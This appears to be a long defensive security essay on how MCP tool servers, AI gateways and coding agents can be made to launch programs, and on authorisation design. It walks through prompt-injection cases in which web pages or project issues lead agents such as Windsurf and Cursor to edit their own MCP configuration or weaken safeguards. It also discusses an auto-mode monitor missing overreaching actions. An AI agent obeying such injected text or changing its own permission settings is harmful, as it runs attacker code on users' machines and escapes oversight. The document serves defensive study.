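OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and an estimated total of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to flyingpenguin, the downloads include 73 million of MCP's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a framework built on the kit. Installing FastMCP also installs the kit, so one installation can count twice, and automated builds often download the same package repeatedly. The strongest evidence is that the researchers ran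 commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to developers.

### Who should have prevented it

OX Security wanted the MCP kits changed so that every product built on them would benefit. It suggested that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Failing that, the kits could require developers to flag a call as unsafe before it could run arbitrary commands. The firm also proposed a built-in allowlist and signed descriptions for servers in public marketplaces.

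Anthropic declined, saying in a reply quoted by flyingpenguin that launching a command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain's maintainers replied that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP's maintainers replied that the protocol starts a process by design. Anthropic later revised its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters, according to ITPro, but did not change the code.

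Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains why the official kits do not try to protect a stdio server and its client from each other. A malicious server already runs code on the machine, because someone started it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it started. The stdio transport "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants a server to run with fewer privileges has to provide the isolation. The policy does count authentication and authorisation bypasses in the official kits as vulnerabilities, along with injection bugs.

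The maintainers are right that a kit cannot make the authorisation decision. It receives a command from the application without the caller's key or role, so it cannot tell Ana from Ben. Only the gateway has that information. But the maintainers' argument about clients and servers does not fit the LiteLLM attack, where the attacker was a caller elsewhere on the network who could choose the server, and was at neither end of the stdio connection. Anthropic also told OX Security that the behaviour requires a user's explicit permission for a change to a file. That describes a desktop application with someone using it, whereas a gateway that receives requests from forty applications normally has nobody present to ask.

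OX Security's best evidence is that developers of more than a dozen products made the same mistake, so a warning in the documentation is probably not enough. A flag for unsafe calls would also help with the inventory, since a reviewer could search the code for it. But the flag would have done little for LiteLLM. Its developers intended administrators to name new commands, so they would presumably have set the flag, and the preview endpoints would still have lacked a role check. A built-in allowlist also protects less than it seems to, as OX Security's researchers got past one in Flowise.

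The proposal to let users choose only from predefined commands is much stronger. Ana could then have previewed only servers that the operator had already approved, even with the role check missing. However, Ben could no longer add a new kind of stdio server through the web interface, and someone would have to change the deployment each time. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for a gateway that many people share.

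In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026) considers the focus on MCP a mistake because many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Since about 2015, Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code in notebooks, has started programs from a file with almost the same fields as an MCP entry. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, runs scripts from a folder called hooks. Hooks aren't generally considered a flaw in themselves, but in 2024 a bug let a malicious repository write into the folder while a user was copying the repository, which was a serious vulnerability. Hirschberg argues that the danger begins when untrusted input can reach a setting that runs code.

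Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells software that detects suspicious programs as they run, and OX Security sells a product that flags unsafe MCP configurations, so both sides have a commercial interest. But Hirschberg's distinction fits LiteLLM well. The configuration endpoint and the guardrails could run code without involving MCP, so no change to the MCP kits would have fixed either.

One of Hirschberg's own examples suggests that the pattern is unsafe despite its long history. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, runs the installation scripts included in packages. In late 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud used those scripts to spread through more than 795 packages.

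Hirschberg also concedes that AI agents have changed the problem. The older tools rely on a person reviewing a configuration file before anything runs it. An agent can write such a file after reading a malicious web page, as OX Security demonstrated with the code editor Windsurf. When an agent can edit an executable setting, the list of people who can write it has to include anyone whose text the agent might read.

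## Protecting configuration files that projects and agents can change

A developer's laptop usually has no gateway to check keys or roles, so anyone who can write to a coding agent's configuration file has permission to launch programs. Ana can edit her agent's file, but it may have come with a project she downloaded or from a link she clicked, and the agent may have changed it since.

The usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval first. This protects Ana only if the agent asks before anything runs, shows her what will run, and asks again if the file changes.

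### Project files that take effect before the user agrees

Coding agents let a team keep shared settings in the project's repository, so that everyone who downloads a copy gets the same tools. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change those settings on every colleague's machine. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports three ways to abuse this in Claude Code. Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user first opens it in a folder.

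One involved hooks, which are commands that an agent runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Claude Code ran a project's hooks as soon as the user accepted the dialog. The dialog's only warning was that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code prompted for approval before running ordinary shell commands, so the researchers expected another prompt before the hooks ran, but none appeared. Anthropic's fix in August 2025 was to make the warning clearer.

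A project's MCP servers could start even earlier. Claude Code has settings that approve such servers automatically, and a project could include those settings in its own files, so its command ran while the trust dialog was still open (CVE-2025-59536). A malicious project could also redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server and collect the user's Anthropic API key before the user had agreed to anything (CVE-2026-21852). Claude Code now waits for the user to accept before it starts the servers or makes any network requests.

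These fixes suggest that, until the user agrees, an agent may read a project's settings to display them but must not start a process, send a request or set an environment variable because of them. The agent must also store the user's answer outside the project, so that the project's authors cannot supply it themselves.

Even when a tool asks before it acts, a single approval can cover more than the user realises. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, automatically loaded MCP servers from a project's files, which could expose a developer's cloud credentials. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) notes that the user first had to trust the workspace. Wiz objected that Amazon Q had not asked the user about the servers themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). AWS in effect accepted this objection with its fix, because Amazon Q now flags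 each untrusted server and lets the developer reject its command before it runs.

Other tools still ask only once before they start a project's programs. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports on four command-line agents that do this, and in most of them the default answer is yes. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, the research behind that report, found that Claude Code's dialog used to warn about a project's MCP servers and offer to leave them out. It also found that version 2.1 removed the warning, which shows that a later redesign can undo a fix that consists of wording.

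A better dialog would still miss some of the ways a project can run code. In Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), researchers used a project's settings to change the PATH variable, so that Claude Code ran a program from the repository when it tried to call Git at startup. The project contained no hook or MCP entry for a reviewer to notice. Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without valuable credentials. This is inconvenient, but in one real campaign, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects, which then ran code through a popular editor.

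### Install links and the exact command

Some applications let a website or message include a link that adds an MCP server. Clicking the link opens the application, which shows a dialog and then adds the server's entry to the configuration file. The user never sees the file, so the dialog is their only chance to inspect the command in that entry.

In 2025, the approval dialog in Cursor, an AI code editor, left out a command's arguments, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54133 Detail*. Users approving a command such as python or npx therefore saw little more than the name of a launcher.

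*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), usually cited as SEP-1024, sets a minimum for such dialogs. It was proposed in July 2025 and is now final. It requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command and every argument without truncation, warn that the operation may be dangerous, offer a way to cancel, and proceed only after the user takes a deliberate step such as clicking a button. Model Context Protocol's security guidance repeats these rules and adds further recommendations, such as highlighting commands that touch sensitive folders and warning that the server will have the client's own privileges.

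Delimarsky cited Cursor as a client that already had a consent dialog. But GCVE (2025) records a November 2025 flaw in Cursor versions up to 1.7.28. A crafted link could skip the correct warning and hide the command. In July 2026, Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* reported that the dialog in the latest release still did not reliably show the whole command.

A dialog that met every requirement would leave other gaps. Delimarsky acknowledges that an attacker can write a command that looks legitimate. If Ana sees that a link will run npx with a package name, she knows the exact command but not what the package does. SEP-1024 also applies only when someone installs a server, and it has no rule for an entry that changes afterwards.

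### When the agent can write the file

Windsurf, another AI code editor, allowed its agent to write mcp.json, the file that lists the agent's own MCP servers. In OX Security's demonstration, a user copied a harmless-looking prompt from a web page. When Windsurf fetched the page, the site served it different content, including an instruction to add a server. Windsurf edited the file without showing the user the change, then immediately started the new server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.0.

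Nobody had given Windsurf's agent launch permission as such. It had permission to edit text files, and one of those files started programs.

Cursor had tried to prevent this in 2025 by requiring approval before its agent edited a dotfile, a file, usually for settings, whose name begins with a dot. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), the agent could still create a new dotfile without approval. An injected instruction could therefore make it create an MCP file in a project that had none. Researchers at Aim Security, quoted by SC Media, also found that Cursor saved a suggested edit to the MCP file to disk before showing it to the user, so the command ran even if the user rejected the edit. NVD lists 1.3.9 as the first fixed version.

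Relying on the model to refuse malicious requests to change its configuration files would be unwise. Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, a set of tests that hides malicious requests in a project's issues (bug reports and feature requests). Requests to weaken an agent's safeguards by changing its configuration files succeeded 84.7% of the time.

Protection therefore has to come from outside the model. It should stop the agent from creating, replacing or editing a launch file, and keep any proposed change in a separate place until the user accepts it. A rule in the agent's editing tool is not enough, because an agent that can run shell commands can use them to write the file. The agent normally runs as Ana, who can write her own settings, so the operating system has to distinguish the agent from her, through file ownership or a sandbox.

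Anthropic's Claude Code has a softer barrier in its auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to the agent's own permission settings among the actions this model should block. In Anthropic's tests, however, the model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that version control makes them easy to inspect. That reasoning works for source code, but any such exemption should leave out launch files, because the program may already have run by the time Ana inspects the change.

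### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Cursor used to ask users to approve each MCP server in a project once, and then remember the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that someone could add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change its command. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project. The attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to files on the victim's machine (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-54136*, 2025). A disgruntled colleague might already have that access, and a stolen GitHub token could provide it.

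Cursor released a fix 13 days after the report. Since version 1.3, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new prompt.

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, describes a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Once a user trusts a folder, these agents load later changes to its configuration without asking again. Mindgard reported this in February 2026, and all three companies declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, which users should check through ordinary code review. OpenAI worried that repeated prompts would cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Google said the behaviour was intended.

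The companies reasonably argue that someone who can commit to a trusted project can also put malicious code in its tests, which Ana may well run the same morning. A new prompt for MCP entries would not prevent this, and Mindgard does not fully answer the point. But an MCP entry runs as soon as Ana opens the agent, before she has looked at the new commit. Mindgard adds that a reviewer could easily miss one changed word in a forty-file update, or not know that the word starts a program.

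Mindgard has the better case on fatigue. A project's launch settings often stay the same for months, so users would see no extra prompts in most weeks. Microsoft's editor, VS Code, already requires confirmation when a server's configuration changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex now similarly skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. But Datadog found in August 2026 that Codex still started a project's MCP servers once the user trusted the folder.

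### A hash-bound approval, step by step

Codex recognises a changed hook by its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short value, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs that give the same one. An agent can use it to tie an approval to the contents of an entry:

```text
fingerprint = SHA-256(command, arguments, environment, working directory)
start the program only if fingerprint is in the approved list
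```

In the first example of a configuration entry, the notes server's command is node, and its arguments are the script /opt/notes/server.js and the folder /home/ana/notes. When Ana approves the entry, the agent computes a fingerprint, F1, and stores it outside the project. The fingerprint does not cover the entry's label, "notes".

A colleague then renames the entry "team-notes". At the next start, the agent hashes the same command, arguments, environment and working directory, gets F1 again, and starts the server without a prompt. Later, someone shortens the folder path to /home/ana. The fingerprint is now F2, which is not in the approved list, so the agent does not start the server and shows Ana the old and new arguments. Removing that one word from the path would have made the server work on her whole home folder, including her SSH keys.

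| Change since approval | Approval tied to the name | Approval tied to the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Entry renamed | Agent asks again | Server starts |
| Folder argument changed | Server starts | Agent asks again |
| Script server.js rewritten | Server starts | Server starts, unless the fingerprint covers the script |

The agent must encode the arguments so that one argument containing a space gives a different hash from two separate arguments. It also has to start the program from the values it hashed, because the file could change before a second read. If the hash includes the value of a secret token, every new token cancels the approval.

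Keeping an approval after a server is renamed is also risky. If Ana has told the agent always to allow tool calls from "notes", another server could later take that name and gain the permission, unless the agent ties that rule to the fingerprint as well. Cursor avoids this by requiring a new approval after any change, though this causes some unnecessary prompts.

The last row of the table describes the most serious limit. Datadog notes that Codex's hash covers a hook's definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker can rewrite the script without changing the definition. Mindgard proposes also hashing the files that an entry refers to. That would catch a change to server.js, but it would miss changes to any other files the script loads, and an npx entry without a pinned version can fetch new code without changing the hash.

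The approved list also needs protection, because adding a line to it grants launch permission. Codex keeps its approved hashes in the user's settings file. According to its source code on docs.rs, the Codex add-on *sidekick 0.7.0* prepares entries for that file to approve its own hook. This is presumably for the convenience of people who chose to install it, but malicious software running under Ana's account could do the same, and so could her agent if it can write to the file.

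### What the 93% figure shows

All of these checks end with a question to the user, so their value depends partly on how people answer. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, argue that narrow permissions shift work onto users, and mention Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's post on building auto mode, which gives no sample size, time period or breakdown by type of request.

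Users approve 93% of requests, but this alone doesn't show that they are careless, because the figure doesn't measure how many requests they should have refused. Suppose Claude Code asks 1,000 questions and ten of them concern dangerous commands. A perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99%, and someone who never reads the prompts would approve all 1,000.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts and an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

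The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual review doing badly. Even with these reservations, the gap is too wide for the prompts to look dependable.

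The implications for launch prompts are less clear. Anthropic tested prompts in the middle of a session, whereas a question about a changed MCP entry might appear once in several months. A rare prompt that shows exactly what changed may get more attention than the fiftieth request to run a command. People do reject some prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though no doubt often because they want the work done differently. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous request.

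Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Auto mode is unlikely to fill this gap, because it reviews tool calls, which come after an MCP server has started.

Asking for the user's consent still helps, because it shows changes that would otherwise be silent and gives an attentive user a chance to stop an attack. But it is too weak to be the only barrier on a machine that holds valuable credentials.

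### Server lists that only an administrator can change

An organisation can decide which servers are allowed instead of asking each user in a dialog. Adversa AI recommends a centrally managed allowlist of named servers from known sources that blocks everything else, whether a user or an agent tries to install it. A project's file could then request a server from the list but could not define one. If someone changed the notes server's folder, the agent would refuse to start it without showing Ana a dialog to approve.

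*Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how administrators can control Codex centrally by installing hooks on every developer's machine through the company's device-management system. Codex runs these hooks without prompting the developer, who cannot switch them off from its hook menu. Such a hook can inspect each shell command before the agent runs it.

This works only if the list is stored where neither the developer's account nor the agent can write. The list should also identify each server by its full command or fingerprint, because listing only names would repeat Cursor's mistake.

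If the list is sent over a network or kept in a shared folder, the administrator can sign it. The agent checks the signature against a public key that the administrator installed earlier, and rejects the list if anyone has changed it since it was signed. Delimarsky suggests using signatures in addition to consent. A signature shows who approved the list, but the approved servers may still be unsafe. The list also needs a version number or expiry date for the agent to check. Otherwise, an attacker could give the agent an old signed list that includes a server the administrator has since removed.

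Developers who find a central list too restrictive may install a different agent that ignores it. Anyone who can change the centrally managed hooks can run a program on every developer's machine at once, without a prompt, so the device-management system needs stricter protection than any single laptop.

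## Deciding whether a valid credential is enough

Ana runs a small gateway on her own laptop. She is its only user, and it has a single key. She can already start any program from a terminal, so a role with launch permission would give her no new access, and there are no other users to withhold the permission from.

### The case for relying on the key alone

The two decision rules differ only when the holder of a valid key has a role that does not permit the operation. If every key holder may start programs, the rules always produce the same decision.

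Roles also have drawbacks. Someone has to define them, assign them and keep them up to date, and the code that checks them can contain mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles include keeping a design as small and simple as possible, which is a reason to use a single check here. A role also wouldn't protect Ana from malware on the laptop, because malware running under her account can start programs without going through the gateway.

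The developers of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can message and that can run shell commands, openly take this position. Under their *Security trust model*, anyone who authenticates as an operator or can edit the gateway's configuration files is trusted across the whole gateway. By default, the assistant runs commands on the host without asking for approval. The developers describe this as an intended convenience and do not accept it as a vulnerability on its own.

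A valid credential is enough only if each gateway serves either one operator or a team whose members trust one another. Preferably, each gateway also has its own operating-system account or machine. The operator must also control who can message the assistant, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, even if they have never held a key.

OpenClaw's earlier guidance was written for a personal assistant with a single user. The current version also covers teams, and it describes the named roles that limit what each teammate's connections can do as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". The roles can prevent mistakes between colleagues, but nobody should expect them to contain a hostile colleague. That seems right for this product, since a teammate with a narrow role might ask the agent to run a command that the role doesn't permit.

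### When an agent holds the key

Once Ana connects an agent to her gateway, other people can influence the requests it makes with her key. Someone who writes a web page that the agent reads can steer it through prompt injection.

OpenClaw's developers accept this and tell operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage it could do. The software has a guard to stop the model from changing settings reserved for the operator. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* records that the guard missed several of those settings, including the sandbox policy and the configuration of MCP servers. A model manipulated by an attacker could therefore have saved changes to them if it had access to a tool meant only for the owner. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw.

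OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* explains how one such gap arose. The developers kept a list of settings that the model could not change, but the software gained new settings faster than they updated the list. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, they would instead have listed the settings the model could change, and each new setting would have stayed protected until someone added it.

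OpenClaw treats its operators as equals, but it still gives some credentials less power than others. A client with permission to write messages could indirectly change who was allowed to contact the assistant, which otherwise required administrator permission. According to OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9*, the developers fixed this in version 2026.3.24.

A credential covers everything an agent may ever need to do, but each request requires only a small part of that access. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to read and export records. A user asks it to summarise an attachment that contains an instruction to export everything. The agent's credential is valid for the export, so a check of the credential alone allows it.

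A role check would also allow the export if the agent's role includes exporting. Roles help by blocking operations that an agent never needs. For example, an agent that summarises records has no reason to add a tool server, so its role can leave out launch permission.

Keeping everything on one machine also gives less protection than it seems to. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-go, a library for building MCP servers, that could let a web page in a user's browser reach a server meant to accept connections only from local software, and then call its tools. Requiring a key would normally stop such a page, so Ana has a reason to keep hers even though she is the only user.

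### Shared gateways and shared keys

On a gateway that serves forty applications, many key holders have no reason to start programs on the host. An invoicing application, for example, has a key so that it can send prompts to a model. Anyone who breaks into that application or can read its configuration can use the same key.

Agents often share keys. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. A narrow role still limits what an agent can do with a shared key, but the gateway's log can't show which agent used it.

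In some products, a valid login proves very little, as OX Security found with Bisheng's open registration. *GitLab Patches 9.9-Rated AI Gateway Flaw Allowing Command Execution* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitLab patched a flaw in its AI Gateway that could let authenticated users escape a sandbox and run commands on self-hosted systems. The flaw was rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity even though an attacker needs to log in to exploit it.

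### How the risk grows with the number of keys

Consider a gateway with 200 keys, any of which can start a program. Assume that each key has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year and that the leaks are independent. Each key then has a 99% chance of staying secret, and the chance that all 200 do is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one leaks is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If only three administrator keys can start programs, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. The other 197 keys still leak as often as before, but a thief who gets one can't use it to start a program.

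The 1% is an illustration and not a measured rate. Changing it, or dropping the assumption of independence, gives quite different results:

| Keys that can start a program | How they leak | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Independently, 1% each | 87% |
| 3 | Independently, 1% each | 3% |
| 200 | Independently, 0.1% each | 18% |
| 3 | Independently, 0.1% each | 0.3% |
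| 200 | In 40 groups of five that leak together, 1% per group | 33% |
| 200 | All together from one store, 1% for the store | 1% |
| 3 | Independently, 10% each | 27% |

The least realistic assumption is that keys leak independently. A company may keep many keys in one place, and a single break-in can expose them all, as when the intruders in Microsoft's case copied a gateway's table of keys. If keys leak together, a leak in any one year is less likely than if they leaked independently, but each leak exposes more keys. An attacker who needs only one key to start a program gains little from the others, but the operator has to replace them all.

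Administrator keys might also be more likely to leak than ordinary ones, because attackers look for them. But each of the three keys would need about a 49% chance of leaking in a year before a leak among them was as likely as a leak among 200 ordinary keys with a 1% chance each.

The calculation leaves out attacks that don't need a leak. An employee can misuse a key the company issued them, and prompt injection can misdirect an agent whose key stays secret. The calculation also excludes whether a thief can reach the gateway over the network, which could make the true risk lower.

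The largest omission is a flaw that turns an ordinary key into an administrator's, like the one Obsidian Security found in LiteLLM. While such a flaw exists, any of the 200 keys can again lead to a launch. If there is a 10% chance that a gateway has such a flaw for the whole year, the risk rises from 3% to about 11%. That is still far below 87%, but most of the risk would come from the flaw, so finding such flaws would reduce it more than guarding the three keys.

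### Wiz's scan of public gateways

The calculation also assumes that each key starts out secret, but when Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026, it found 294 of them (9.6%) open to strangers. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 191 of these had no master key and the other 103 still used the same example key published in LiteLLM's setup guide. The guide still contained that key in September, above a comment telling operators to replace it.

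Wiz found the gateways through Shodan, so its result doesn't cover those inside company networks. It may also be out of date. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be decoys or test systems, and nobody has a current figure for real gateways.

Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator if the master key was missing, because setting that key also turns authentication on. A role check doesn't help in that situation, since every caller already has the administrator role.

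LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving out the master key, as "explicitly not in scope". Operators are responsible for setting a key, but the old default gave strangers full control of the gateway when an operator forgot to, and LiteLLM's developers changed it. Wiz's tests also showed that an administrator could use the gateway to obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it runs on. The developers have not restricted this, because they assume that administrators are trustworthy, which means trusting anyone on the internet if the gateway makes every caller an administrator.

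### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the system grants access when the check is missing or goes wrong, and fails closed if the system refuses access. A fire exit should fail open, because trapping people inside is worse than letting an intruder in. A check on launch permission should normally fail closed, because a wrongly refused administrator only loses some time, while a stranger who gets through can run programs on the host.

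#### CVE-2026-59822

LiteLLM could fail open even when the operator had set a strong master key. Its MCP endpoint had its own authentication code, which accepted either a LiteLLM key or a token for an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM was supposed to forward an outside token to that service's MCP server.

According to Shriki, the code first checked whether the credential was a valid LiteLLM key. If it wasn't, the code treated it as a possible outside token, replaced the failed result with an empty identity, and continued as though the caller had authenticated. It never checked that the credential was a real token, so any made-up string worked.

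A caller could then list and use the MCP tools the operator had configured, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026). LiteLLM lets an operator make an MCP server available to every key, and Shriki found that the empty identity could use those servers too. LiteLLM's manual recommends this setting only for low-risk servers such as calendars, so an operator who followed the advice would have exposed less. But a stranger could have run commands if any of the available tools allowed it.

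The role-based rule, applied strictly, would have refused these requests, because a made-up string has no owner and therefore no role or permissions. LiteLLM's code instead accepted callers with an empty identity.

Wiz confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of gateways on the internet and saw attackers use it against its own decoys. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 2 September, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0 and advised operators who couldn't upgrade to disable the MCP routes or block them at a proxy.

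Upgrading only to version 1.84.0 is no longer safe, because OffSeq's Threat Radar (2026) lists a critical flaw, published on 6 December, that lets someone without a key read files. The fixed versions are 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5.

#### CVE-2026-90898

Bifrost, another open-source AI gateway, had a simpler problem. Its management interface required no authentication by default. Anyone who could reach it could register a stdio server, and Bifrost would immediately run the command specified for that server. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

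The LiteLLM preview flaw let any caller with a valid key start a program. Bifrost required no key, so even checking for a valid one would have been an improvement.

A Bifrost gateway's exposure depended on how the operator installed it. By default, the ordinary program accepts management connections only from the machine it runs on. The official version for Docker, a system for running software in containers, listens on every network interface, so other machines can make management connections if the operator publishes the management port.

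Bifrost 2.1.0 refuses to register a stdio server for an unauthenticated caller. Operators who can't upgrade can turn on management authentication with strong credentials and keep the interface off untrusted networks. Version 2.0.0 is not enough, because it fixed only a related flaw that let a caller make Bifrost download a plugin from a web address and, on some builds, run its code. JFrog's *Bifrost is vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes that flaw. The same default made both attacks possible. JFrog advises operators to treat any gateway that was exposed without authentication as compromised and to replace its keys.

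#### Refusing to start

Defaults like these are understandable, because people trying out a tool want it to work before they have configured anything. MCP Connect, a bridge that starts MCP servers on request, checked a caller's token only if the operator had set one. By default there was no token, so anyone who could reach the bridge over the network could make it start a program (OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5*).

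mcp-router, a tool that puts several MCP servers behind one address, used to have a similar default. Its developers found a good compromise in version 0.6.3, which OSV's *CVE-2026-81094* describes. The tool now accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator chooses otherwise. If the operator opens it to other machines without setting a token, it refuses to start. Someone experimenting on a laptop still needs no setup, and an operator who forgets the token finds out immediately.

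### Tokens issued for another service

A key from Ana's gateway normally works only there, because no other service has a record of it. But a shared sign-in system may issue tokens for a company's calendar, payroll service and AI gateway, and all three can confirm that any of those tokens is genuine.

The audience of a token is the service it is meant for. Suppose Ana gives the calendar a token, and an attacker breaks into the calendar and copies it. If the gateway checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, the attacker can now use the gateway as Ana. The gateway should therefore apply a stricter test, where s is the gateway itself:

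valid(k, s) = genuine(k) and not expired(k) and audience(k) = s

With the audience check, the gateway rejects the calendar's token even though the token is genuine and belongs to Ana. The gateway still needs a role check, because a token issued for the gateway may belong to someone who should not start programs.

In token passthrough, a server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server, then forwards it to another service. The Model Context Protocol forbids this and requires MCP servers to reject any token not issued specifically for them. Without that rule, a thief could send a stolen token through an MCP server and collect whatever data the other service returns.

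Passthrough also makes an attack harder to investigate. The MCP server may be unable to read a token meant for another service, in which case it can't tell its clients apart. The other service's log may show a request as coming from the wrong party and omit the server that forwarded it. Rate limits and other controls can also fail if they depend on knowing which service a token was for.

CVE-2026-59822 arose from a design in which LiteLLM was supposed to accept tokens meant for GitHub but had no way to validate them, so its code had to let them through unchecked. Careful error handling might have rejected obviously invalid tokens, but it would not have shown that the holder of a genuine GitHub token was allowed to use the gateway.

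Passthrough has a benefit, because GitHub applies Ana's permissions when the gateway forwards her own GitHub token. If the gateway instead used a powerful token of its own, it could become a confused deputy. Using two separate tokens keeps that benefit. Ana presents one issued for the gateway, and the gateway contacts GitHub with another, issued for GitHub on her behalf. This takes more work to set up, but each service checks a token issued for it.

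### A rule for choosing

A designer can start by listing everyone who could cause a valid request to reach the gateway: people who hold keys, anyone who can read a key from an application or a shared file, and anyone who writes text that might steer an agent with a key. Then the designer asks whether each of them may already start any program *under the account the gateway uses*. If all of them may, a valid credential is enough; otherwise, launch permission needs a role.

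The account matters because Ana may run whatever she likes on her laptop but not on a company server, where the gateway's account can read every provider key.

| Arrangement | Who could cause a valid request | Is a credential enough to start a program? |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway on Ana's laptop, with no agent | Ana | Yes |
| The same gateway, with an agent that reads web pages | Ana and the authors of those pages | For Ana, yes. The agent needs its own key and a role without launch permission |
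| A server whose only users are three administrators with full control of it | The three administrators | Yes, as long as no application or agent has a key |
| A gateway that serves forty applications | Their developers, and anyone who breaks into one of them | No |
| A gateway with open registration | Anyone who can connect | No |

A "yes" in the table holds only if the gateway requires the credential, the operator has replaced any default key, and the gateway refuses tokens meant for other services. If any of these conditions fails, more people could cause a valid request than the designer thinks.

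Someone setting up their own gateway can apply the rule directly, and should reapply it whenever a new user, application or agent gets a key. Developers of a gateway product can't, because they don't know where their customers will run it. LangFlow and Bifrost both had defaults that made some sense on a single machine but became dangerous on a shared server. A product that can start programs should therefore include the role check from the beginning and give its first user the administrator role. This adds almost no work for Ana while she is alone on her gateway, and when a colleague joins, the colleague's key won't include permission to start programs.

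## Assigning the permission to launch programs by role

When a colleague joins Ana's gateway, someone has to choose their role and decide what it permits. If the only roles are "user" and "administrator", a colleague who looks after the tool servers will probably become an administrator, which would also give them control over everyone else's keys and roles.

### Users, roles and permissions

In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first formal model of role-based access control (RBAC). They had in mind organisations such as hospitals and banks, which own the data that their employees use. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting the doctor pass that permission on to a nurse.

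They called an operation together with the data it uses a transaction, and set three rules:

1. A person can carry out a transaction only while they have an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the person is authorised to take on.
3. The transaction must be one that the role is authorised to perform.

Logging in is the only activity that does not count as a transaction, so a valid credential only lets someone take up a role. LiteLLM broke the third rule by running previews for anyone with a valid key.

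Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, built a fuller model around two relations. User assignment (UA) pairs users with roles, and permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with roles. One user can have several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. In a session, a user activates some or all of their roles. The permissions available in session s are:

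permissions(s) = every p such that (p, r) ∈ PA for some role r active in s

The role-based decision rule, which assumed one role per key, then becomes:

allow(k, op) = valid(k) and op ∈ permissions(session(k))

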